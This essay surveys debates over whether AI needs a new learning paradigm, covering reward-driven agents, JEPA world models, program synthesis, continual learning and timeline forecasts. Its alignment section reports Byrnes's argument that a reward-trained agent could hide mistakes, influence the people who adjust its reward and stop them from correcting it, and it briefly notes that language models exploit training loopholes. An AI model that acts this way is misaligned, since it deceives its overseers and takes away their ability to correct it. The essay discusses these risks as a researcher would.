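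### Missing rewards, slow feedback and wasteful exploration

Many worthwhile goals have no obvious reward. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable signals, such as exam results, profits, error rates and heart rates, and suggest that a neural network could combine them into a reward that fits what a user wants. If someone asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. This widens the range of tasks an agent could learn, but a measurement is only a stand-in for the goal. A person can improve all three numbers while ignoring a painful knee. For the work of a historian or a judge, it is hard even to decide what to measure.

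Silver and Sutton propose using the user's satisfaction to correct the reward over time. This helps when the user can tell whether things are going well, but a client may be satisfied with bad legal advice for years.

Slow feedback is a problem even when the reward is perfect, as with research projects that each take six months to evaluate. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that trials of new drugs will still take time, and they say this could slow AI's self-improvement. Such delays would also slow their own method. Temporal-difference learning eases the problem by letting an agent learn from interim estimates, such as those based on a project's early results, but the agent still needs a source for those estimates. A world model also helps if it is accurate.

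Exploration without human knowledge can also be extremely inefficient. If an agent gets its first reward only by typing a particular ten-character command on a keyboard with 30 keys, there are about 590 trillion possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take nearly 19 years, while one sentence from a manual would immediately tell the agent what to type. Curiosity and easier practice tasks would help, but they are unlikely to replace thousands of years of accumulated knowledge efficiently. In the real world, random exploration can also be dangerous, for example when an agent is learning to drive a car.

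The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that learning from text and learning from experience work well together. The games were new to Astra, yet it needed fewer actions than people, presumably because its training helped it choose what to try. This counts against training agents from scratch, but not against Silver and Sutton's more moderate proposal to make experience the main source of further learning.

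### Whether reward-driven learners would be harder to align

Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone worry that brain-like systems would be much harder to *align*, or to make pursue what people intend, than models trained mainly on human text. A model that imitates people picks up many of their ordinary behaviors, such as keeping promises and refusing to hurt others, without anyone having to define them. An agent that learns only from reward has no such starting point, so it will keep a promise only if doing so leads to more reward.

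Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning unlike human thought may be harder to interpret. But they argue that learning from experience also has safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, and developers could gradually correct a faulty reward. For example, if an agent were told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this process to how people adjust the goals they set one another, and concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

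Byrnes argued in a 2025 reply that their proposal leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. An agent that learns to predict its rewards may also learn to influence the people who adjust them. If its reward depends on the user appearing satisfied, hiding a mistake can work as well as fixing it, and is often easier. Gradual correction works only while people can still see the problem and the agent has not learned to stop them from correcting it.

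Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, and some of these models exploit loopholes, as agents did in ARIA's simulated worlds, so the difference is one of degree. But language models still start with a great deal of human behaviour to imitate, which Ineffable's superlearner would lack. Byrnes hopes researchers will work out how the brain's innate rewards produce kindness and then build something similar into an AI. Until they do, he thinks faster progress on brain-like learning is dangerous, even though he expects such learning to succeed.

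## World models and program search

A language model stores what it has learned in weights that predict text. Yann LeCun and François Chollet each propose storing knowledge in another form. LeCun wants a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to actions. Chollet wants a collection of short programs, each carrying out one skill exactly.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

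Someone watching a ball roll across a lawn can predict where it is heading but not how each blade of grass will bend. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next video frame must guess how the grass will bend too. AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, says generative training has been astonishingly successful for language but works badly on camera and sensor data because so much of that data is unpredictable.

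LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It predicts an *encoding* of the missing material, a list of numbers that summarises it, and can leave the grass out of the summary. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that LeCun's group at Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Each training step works as follows:

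1. Software hides parts of a video clip, and an encoder network turns the visible parts into encodings.
2. A second encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden parts. Its encodings of the hidden parts are the targets.
3. A predictor network receives the encodings of the visible parts, together with markers showing where the hidden parts belong, and predicts the targets.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

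The quantity to minimise is

‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with parts hidden, y the whole clip, m the markers, E and Ē the two encoders and P the predictor. The bars mean that one adds up the differences between the two lists, ignoring their signs. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.3, 0.5), the error is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

This training has a trivial solution. If both encoders turned every clip into (0, 0), the predictor could always predict (0, 0) with zero error, but the encodings would contain no information. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to driving, calls this *representation collapse*. The trivial solution still exists for V-JEPA 2, but the model avoids it by never training the second encoder directly. That encoder's weights are a running average of the first encoder's past weights, so gradient descent cannot move the targets towards the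 predictions. Some newer models instead add a penalty, called SIGReg, that makes the encodings spread out evenly in all directions and so penalizes identical encodings.

A JEPA still learns by gradient descent from recorded data with parts missing, as a language model does in pretraining. The two differ in what they predict, and therefore in what their weights encode.

### Planning by imagining actions

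Ordinary video shows what happens but not which action caused it. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The training used no information about which task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the hand's position, its angle and how far the gripper is open. The predictor takes the encoding of the current frame and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next frame.

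A person sets a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. Software samples hundreds of possible actions, and the predictor estimates the encoding each would lead to. The software keeps the actions whose predicted encodings are closest to that of the photograph, samples similar ones and repeats the process. Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoding is a single number, currently 2, and the goal is 7. Actions that add 1, 4 and 6 lead to 3, 6 and 8. The last two are closest, so the next round samples around them and may find the action that adds 5. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and the planning starts again.

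Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations and was initially trained on over a million of them.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
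| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The experiment also supports LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. When the researchers planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, choosing each action took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task. However, they evaluated only a tenth as many actions per round with Cosmos because generating video is slow.

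People did some of the planning in these tests. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the hand holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. In the timed comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. Looking further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

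### What AMI Labs has published since

AMI's main approach to long tasks is a hierarchy of world models. In *H-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues, who all list AMI as an affiliation, stack several JEPAs so that each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and the first predicted state in that plan becomes the goal for the level below. The lowest level chooses the actual movements.

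In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. A single-level model succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level model succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation. The upper levels encoded the robot's location in the maze but left out the position of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. Distances between these encodings increased smoothly along the corridors, whereas the lowest level's encodings made almost every distant point equally far away.

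Zhang and colleagues tested the two possible causes of the improvement separately. Measuring progress with the upper levels' encodings, but without intermediate goals, raised the three-level model's success rate to only 22%. Using intermediate goals without more abstract encodings gave a little over half the full system's success rate. The full improvement therefore required both, at least in this maze. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%, and the three-level model did badly on a task that involved pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to train three levels.

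On video of real robots, the method at first failed completely. The scene changed between recordings but stayed the same within each, so the easiest solution for the network was to encode the background and ignore the arm. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to infer the action taken between two successive encodings. They then compared its plans with recorded movements by people controlling the arm, but did not run the plans on a physical robot. Planning also still requires a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which proposes a faster method, the standard planner starts from 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and refines them 30 to 90 times.

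A larger trial on real robots came from Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents it as part of AMI's programme. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to eight billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given one photograph of the final result and no intermediate ones, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The set-up differs from V-JEPA 2's, so the comparison is loose, but the lower pick-and-place score suggests that V-JEPA 2's result depended heavily on intermediate photographs. π₀.₅, a model that follows written instructions, completed pick-and-place in 53% of trials but never lifted an object when that was the whole task.

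RoboJEPA improved predictably with more training compute. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. World models may therefore need scaling as much as language models do, and suitable data are much scarcer than text. The publication Transformer reports that start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

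Of the tests on the ladder, a world model should help most with adapting when an assumption fails, because the learner can work out the consequences of the new conditions before acting. It might also help a learner notice things nobody has asked about. For example, an assistant that could simulate the results of sending the dismissal letters would find that most of the people dismissed were honest. LeCun's supporters hope for something like this, and think abstract world models could help with aims such as launching a product in a new market. The robot experiments go beyond staged demonstrations, because they report success rates with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. But they involve actions lasting seconds, with the goal given as a photograph, and a photograph can't specify a goal such as dismissing people fairly.

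### Whether text predictors form world models anyway

A 2022 experiment with the board game Othello suggests that predicting text can produce a world model, which would weaken the case for a separate one. According to Transformer, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They found that its internal activity represented the board and that the model used this representation to choose moves.

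Othello is a good test because the list of moves does not directly show what is on the board. Placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, so the disc on one square may change colour many times. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. A model therefore has to track the colours to predict legal moves reliably in games it has never seen, and representing the board is a compact way to do so.

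A later study of taxi routes in New York suggests the opposite. Researchers trained transformers to predict turn-by-turn directions, and the models learned to do so almost perfectly. But the map implied by their internal representations contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. A model can evidently give good directions without a coherent map if the journeys resemble those in its training data. It would probably do worse when a road is closed and it has to find a detour, just as GPT-4 did worse when researchers changed the number base of an addition problem.

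The two results are compatible. An Othello board has 64 squares and a few rules that apply everywhere, while a city has thousands of streets whose layout follows no simple rule. The studies show that predicting sequences can produce a world model but does not guarantee a coherent one. Both used small, specialised models, so they provide little evidence about how coherent the world models inside GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 are. Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a language model can work out how a small world responds to its actions.

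Generating pixels does not guarantee a coherent world either. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an agent can explore for a few minutes. World Labs, which builds a similar system, says such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is." A generated city may look flawless from above but prove inconsistent when someone tries to drive through it. JEPA's advocates would blame this on training that rewards appearance, but the maze results come from one simulated maze and are far from showing that a JEPA could learn a consistent map of New York.

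World models and language models can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, which was among the best scores for a system of its size. If world models succeed in this way, they may become a component of language models rather than replace them.

### Skills as short programs

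Chollet thinks neural networks are poorly suited to skills that require exactness, and uses sorting as an example in *Deep Learning with Python*. A network needs a huge number of examples to learn to sort lists of five numbers, and it still makes occasional mistakes. To sort ten numbers, it needs retraining on even more examples. A sorting program takes a few lines of Python and works on lists of any length.

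Chollet argues that people think in two ways, and that neural networks are good at only one of them. People recognise a beetle by its overall resemblance to other beetles, which is also how networks classify images. People also notice when two things share exactly the same structure, as when a programmer sees that two pieces of code could be one function. He accepts that the difference is partly one of degree, since a large enough network can approximate a program.

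*Program synthesis* finds a program automatically from examples of what it should do. Suppose the examples are

[3, 8, 4] → [8, 16]

[5, 2, 6, 1] → [4, 12]

A search program tries combinations of simple operations until one fits the examples. "Keep the even numbers, double them, reverse the order" works for the first example but wrongly gives [12, 4] for the second. "Keep the even numbers, double them, sort them" works for both. Two examples were enough to identify this explicit rule, which a person can read and check. The rule also applies unchanged to a list of a thousand numbers.

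The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 50³ (125,000) three-step programs and 50⁶ (about 15.6 billion) six-step programs. A computer that tested a million programs a second would get through the six-step programs in a little over four hours, but the ten-step programs would take about 3,100 years, and useful software has thousands of steps.

Chollet proposes using a neural network to guide the search, as intuition guides a programmer who considers only a handful of approaches. If the network could narrow the choice to five operations at each step, there would be only 5⁶, or 15,625, six-step programs to test. But the network may rule out the correct program. If it keeps the correct operation 95% of the time at each step, a correct six-step program remains among the candidates only about 74% of the time.

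Chollet also wants the system to build a library of reusable operations. Suppose three of the six steps form a routine that the system has already saved as a single operation. There are now 51 operations to choose from, but the program needs only four steps, so the number of candidates falls from 15.6 billion to about 6.8 million. He envisions all copies of an AI sharing the library, so that once one copy has solved a problem, the others don't need to solve it again. This would be a form of cumulative learning that doesn't change a network's weights and so avoids catastrophic forgetting.

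The evidence for such a library is thin. In the Continual-ARC experiment, saved programs helped agents with familiar puzzle rules but not measurably with new ones. The agents had saved whole solutions rather than the reusable parts Chollet has in mind, so the result doesn't refute him. It does show that storing skills as code is not enough to make them transfer; a person or a system also has to find the right parts to save.

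### Hybrids of networks and symbols

Systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs are called *neurosymbolic*, and they include some of the best-known achievements in AI. In AlphaGo, for example, people wrote the search procedure that the networks guided. Chollet also cites Waymo's cars, in which networks interpret the sensors and update an engineer-designed three-dimensional model of the surroundings. He expects future systems to learn the symbolic parts as well. Training would then have to combine gradient descent with search, because gradient descent makes small adjustments and there is no halfway point between, say, a sorting step and a reversing step.

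Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded Unreasonable Labs to build a neurosymbolic system for science. He compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data but always has holes. He believes people think with a graph of concepts and can add new ones to it, whereas a trained language model can only recombine what it has stored.

The company's early demonstration doesn't establish this. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on butterfly-wing lattices for decades, so the suggestion could have come entirely from the language model's stored knowledge,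 without the symbolic part.

### Language models that write and run code

Defenders of current methods can reply that language models already do what Chollet proposes. A coding agent writes a program, runs it on the examples, reads the errors and tries again, which is a search through programs guided by a neural network. It can use everything in the programming language and its libraries, so it can produce programs far longer than six steps. Chollet himself considers a model's search through chains of written reasoning to be related to program synthesis. All the leading entries in his 2024 ARC competition either used some search of this kind or adjusted their weights during the test.

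The reply also weakens some of his complaints. He writes that language models add large numbers with only about 70% accuracy, but he exempts models that run the sum as code, which agents can now routinely do. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also counts against his claim that language models cannot recombine what they know into new programs.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) extends this approach to physical tasks by having a language model control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. The model practises each job five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Keeping notes and code is close to Chollet's idea of storing a skill as a program, and the jobs are the kind of task for which LeCun wants a JEPA. Running a JEPA planner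 on the same ten jobs would compare the two approaches more fairly than any argument about how people think.

Chollet could still object that the model's ability to guess good programs comes from pretraining on billions of lines of human code, and that it may guess badly in a field where nobody has written any code. He could add that a person needs far less practice than the model does to become a good programmer. These objections are about how efficiently the model learns, and they don't show that the search has to happen outside a language model.

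Programs would help most with disguised problems and with adapting when an assumption fails. A program for addition works the same way whatever the objects in a problem are called, and it can take the base as an input, so moving from base 10 to base 9 means changing one number. A program for Bayes' theorem can have a separate setting for the probability that a healthy person who has tested positive once will test positive again. But someone still has to notice that the setting needs changing, and the program doesn't help a learner see that the theorem is relevant.

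Searching for small programs from scratch has solved puzzles and other short tasks, but the long programs people use come from language models and human programmers. Both approaches also need a test for when to stop. Two examples may be enough for sorting a list. For deciding whether a chart contains too much information, Epoch's staff would have to judge example charts themselves, and a search would then find whichever program best reproduced their judgements, whether or not it captured what they meant.

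## Whether current methods could reach human level without a new paradigm

The fourth premise is that language models will stall because extending current methods won't let them use knowledge flexibly. World models and agents that learn from scratch are most worth building if this is true. Developers could prove it wrong by training models on so many tasks that few remain unfamiliar, or by adding better memory and modest weight updates. They could also use current models to automate AI research and find whatever is missing.

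### Practice on a very wide range of tasks

Training a model on every combination of tasks that a job might involve is impossible, but it may not be necessary. A model that practises in thousands of different environments might learn general habits, such as exploring, keeping notes and recovering from mistakes. A reader's reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that this practice could teach models to act in new situations, much as pretraining gave them common sense. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this. In September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation of this kind.

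Dwarkesh Patel objects that jobs contain too many small, local tasks to train a model for each one. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel points out that the training would cover only one laboratory's way of preparing slides and somebody would have to start again for the next small task, whereas a new colleague would need only a few words of correction.

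He also cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to give an improvement like that between two GPT generations. Ord had few public figures to work with, and models improved faster in 2026 than his estimate would suggest, partly because of better midtraining. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the September discussion, Millidge says midtraining takes a model about 80% of the way to the level it reaches after reinforcement learning.

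A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site proposed settling the matter by checking whether models trained in more environments learn new tasks faster after release. A developer could train otherwise identical models in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, then give them tasks unlike any of these. If the model trained in 10,000 environments needed much less practice to learn the new tasks than the one trained in 100, wide training would be teaching it how to learn. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't show this, because Astra differs from earlier models in many other ways.

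### Patel's dilemma

Patel argued in December 2025 that this kind of training shows how far away human-level AI is. Paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and if they won't, he argues, human-level AI is not near. He quotes Millidge, who compared laboratories' billions of dollars of spending on experts' worked examples to the era of expert systems and took it as a sign that models still lack the core of learning. Patel also cites robotics. People need very little practice to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough and the missing part is a system that can learn.

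One reply is that teaching a skill once, before release, is cheaper than having a model learn it separately at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one employer. The dilemma also depends on what "soon" means. OpenAI and Anthropic now replace their leading models every few months, so even if a model that learns on the job is only two years away, a training run can pay for itself long before then.

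The reply about general habits goes further, because on this view the two kinds of learning are compatible. A model may acquire the ability to learn after release through practice before release.

The same reader also argues that the relevant learner is a company's whole collection of agents, not one agent. Suppose a person needs ten hours to learn a skill and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. Ten thousand copies working at once could gather those 10,000 hours in one hour, although people or other agents would still have to build the practice tasks and run the training. This works only where many copies can try the same thing. The reader's own exception is winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Learning a single client's taste is another, for the same reason.

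Patel's dilemma is good evidence that laboratories did not expect models to learn on the job within months. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years. Patel himself expected continual learning to improve gradually, with laboratories releasing a first version in 2026 and taking another five to ten years to reach human level.

### Memory and small weight updates

An agent's notes can hold the details of a workplace, and training can then move the most useful lessons into its weights. Patel reports a version of this that Millidge suggested to him, in which agents do different jobs and a shared model learns in batches from what they learned. Parts of this already exist. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that the coding company Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it does better than the last.

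According to 张, O'Neill said that both supervised fine-tuning and distillation from a model's own answers cause catastrophic forgetting after several hundred small updates. A model updated every night would reach that number within a year. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves general ability better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that if developers keep training the same base model, its improvement eventually levels off, which is why they go back and train a new one.

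These are practitioners' remarks, not published experiments, but they concern much longer sequences of updates than the three-skill sequence in the self-distillation study. They suggest that modest updates could keep a model current for months, and that nobody yet knows how to use such updates to build expertise over years.

Learning on the job also poses a commercial problem. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that a company whose model learned from its work would have its own version of the model, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. Notes are easier to carry over to a new model. Another reader points out that an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of five to ten, which no manager would tolerate.

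### How much has to change before a method is new

Suppose a developer takes an ordinary language model and trains it every night on records of the day's work. The model still learns from text, demonstrations and rewards, and stores what it learns in its weights. The only difference in timing is that it now learns after release. If a learning paradigm is a combination of signal, timing and form of knowledge, this model is, strictly speaking, part of a new one.

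That result seems wrong if only the release schedule changes. Millidge, O'Neill and John Schulman, the third member of the September panel, expect the gap between releases to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour. Picking one of these intervals as the start of a new paradigm would be arbitrary.

Who decides what the model learns matters more. If engineers choose the records, write the tests and discard the bad updates, nightly training is just current development done faster. But if the model itself selects what to keep from each day, connects it with what it has already learned, and continues improving for months, it would be doing what critics say language models can't, even with the same network design and gradient descent.

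Scott Alexander suggests another measure in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent a common ancestor human-level AI would share with today's language models. The nightly model would branch off after the reasoning models of 2024, so by this measure it is a small change, regardless of what it can do. Yann LeCun's preferred systems would branch off before the language model, but could still descend from the deep learning of about 2010.

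The fourth premise therefore covers two different claims. Developers very plausibly need to add something to current models, and many defenders of current methods would agree. The claim that they have to replace the pretrained text predictor is much stronger. Failures to learn on the job don't establish it, since a successful nightly model would fix those failures without replacing anything.

### Letting models do the research

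A developer that doesn't know what current methods lack might use its models to find out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration.

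Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the researchers themselves must have sped up far more than twofold. AI progress comes from using more computing in training and from better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of computing. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

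Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing is unchanged, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

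This would matter greatly for the fourth premise. Patel's critic in the December discussion argued that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the normal pace, automated research could compress most of that time into one to three years. METR's doubling would only cut ten years to five, so the argument holds only if the speedup keeps growing.

The evidence also has serious gaps. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Thomas Kwa argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. A team that used to spend half its time on other work could at most double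 its output.

In December, Patel compared the plan to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how learning works. O'Neill worries that progress will stall because AI needs a new method that current AI can't invent. He distinguishes automated research, which has a clear goal to optimise, from the open-ended science that changes a field's direction. While DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token in large amounts of text, a choice O'Neill attributes to human intuition rather than optimisation.

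METR's evidence doesn't answer O'Neill's objection because it comes largely from tasks with clear answers. TasteVal doesn't answer it either, because it supplies both the problem and the score. When models had to discover a recent training method for themselves, they fell far short. But the ability critics most often say is missing, learning new skills without forgetting old ones, is easier to specify than Radford's idea was. A researcher can test whether a network still remembers its first skill after learning its hundredth, and an automated researcher could run that test on thousands of proposed methods. The test would give the search a goal, although the method that works best in small networks may fail in large ones.

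Even if automated researchers discovered a new learning paradigm that led to human-level AI, that would not make the fourth premise false as stated. The critics would have been right that a new paradigm was necessary, and wrong only if they had concluded that human-level AI was therefore far away.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated his complaint that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits what they can do at work.

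### What leading researchers think

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, is the most confident in current methods. The title of Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* sums up his view. In 2025 he thought reasoning models could still improve a lot with more computing power, more data and greater efficiency. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is nearly as confident, and suggested in 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it looks. He had said earlier, in a remark quoted in John D. Cook's blog post "AGI, ASI, A*I", that eyeballing the rate of progress "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027".

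Demis Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at roughly 50%. In November, the DeepMind Institute, part of the company he runs, published *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026). The essay lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. The list starts from AGI, so it leaves open whether reaching AGI also requires a paradigm shift.

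Ilya Sutskever thinks the field needs new ideas. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). LeCun is even more certain that scaling language models won't be enough. OpenAI evidently sees some value in alternatives, since Transformer reports that the company hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new network designs.

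The members of the September panel expected rapid progress, but each could imagine it failing. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that within three to four years AI might surpass the best human experts at all mental work done on a computer. He also described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so", and said it might repeat more often than expected. Millidge worried most that models would excel at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment but never quite manage the real world, though he thought this unlikely.

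Most of these people earn their living from the approach they favour, either by selling language models or by raising money for an alternative, so the number on each side is weak evidence of which side is right. Schulman and Hassabis don't claim certainty, which is more informative because their careers would make it easy to do so.

### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long one would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old. If nothing as important has replaced it in that time, the rule gives even odds that something will in the next nine years.

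The same reasoning gives the other probabilities. Suppose the last big advance came *a* years ago, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait between that advance and the next. The share of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *t* years if that share is at least a / (a + t), which has the probability

p = 1 − a / (a + t) = t / (a + t)

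Solving for *t* gives

t = a · p / (1 − p)

For a = 9 and p = 0.25, this is 9 × 0.25 / 0.75, or three years. The answer depends heavily on which past advance one picks from Alexander's list:

| Last advance of the size needed | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
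| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the transformer and deep learning, which is reasonable if LeCun is right about where the field went wrong. Someone who thinks researchers have been looking for an efficient general learner since the 1960s without finding one would use the last row.

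The formula also ignores everything people know about the present except one date. In 1976 the multilayer perceptron was nine years old, so the formula would have given a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. The next entry on Alexander's list came 34 years later. The formula gives a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows how loose the prediction is. Alexander replies that the number of AI researchers is growing extremely fast, which should more than make up for new ideas being harder to find, so he treats the formula as an upper bound on the wait. That is too strong, because it rests on his guess about which effect is larger.

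Even an advance as large as the transformer might not be one that human-level AI needs. It could transform video generation, for example, without helping models learn on the job. If human-level AI needs two separate advances, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

Making full use of a new method also takes time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander thinks most of that time went into building up computing power, which laboratories now have. This argument is persuasive for a method that learns from text, but developers of a world model would still have to wait for somebody to record enough video of people and robots at work.

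Alexander's argument succeeds in its main aim, which is to show that needing a new paradigm does not by itself mean human-level AI must be decades away. But his numbers are too sensitive to his choices to serve as a forecast.

### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its predictions five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the group's forecasters expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

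In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

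The disagreement is even wider than the dates suggest, because outperforming top experts is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional. Timing explains some of the disagreement, since the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report. But the AI Futures Project already expected much faster progress than the panel did at that time. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

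The two groups also reason differently. Lifland and colleagues mostly extend measured trends, such as the quality of models' research judgement and the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. From these, they forecast that the superhuman researcher will arrive between early 2027 and mid-2028. A trend can't show that an idea is missing until its absence slows progress, so the forecasts largely assume that the fourth premise is false, or that automated researchers will deal with it in time. The forecasts also rely on METR's report more than on any other source. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had barely changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer.

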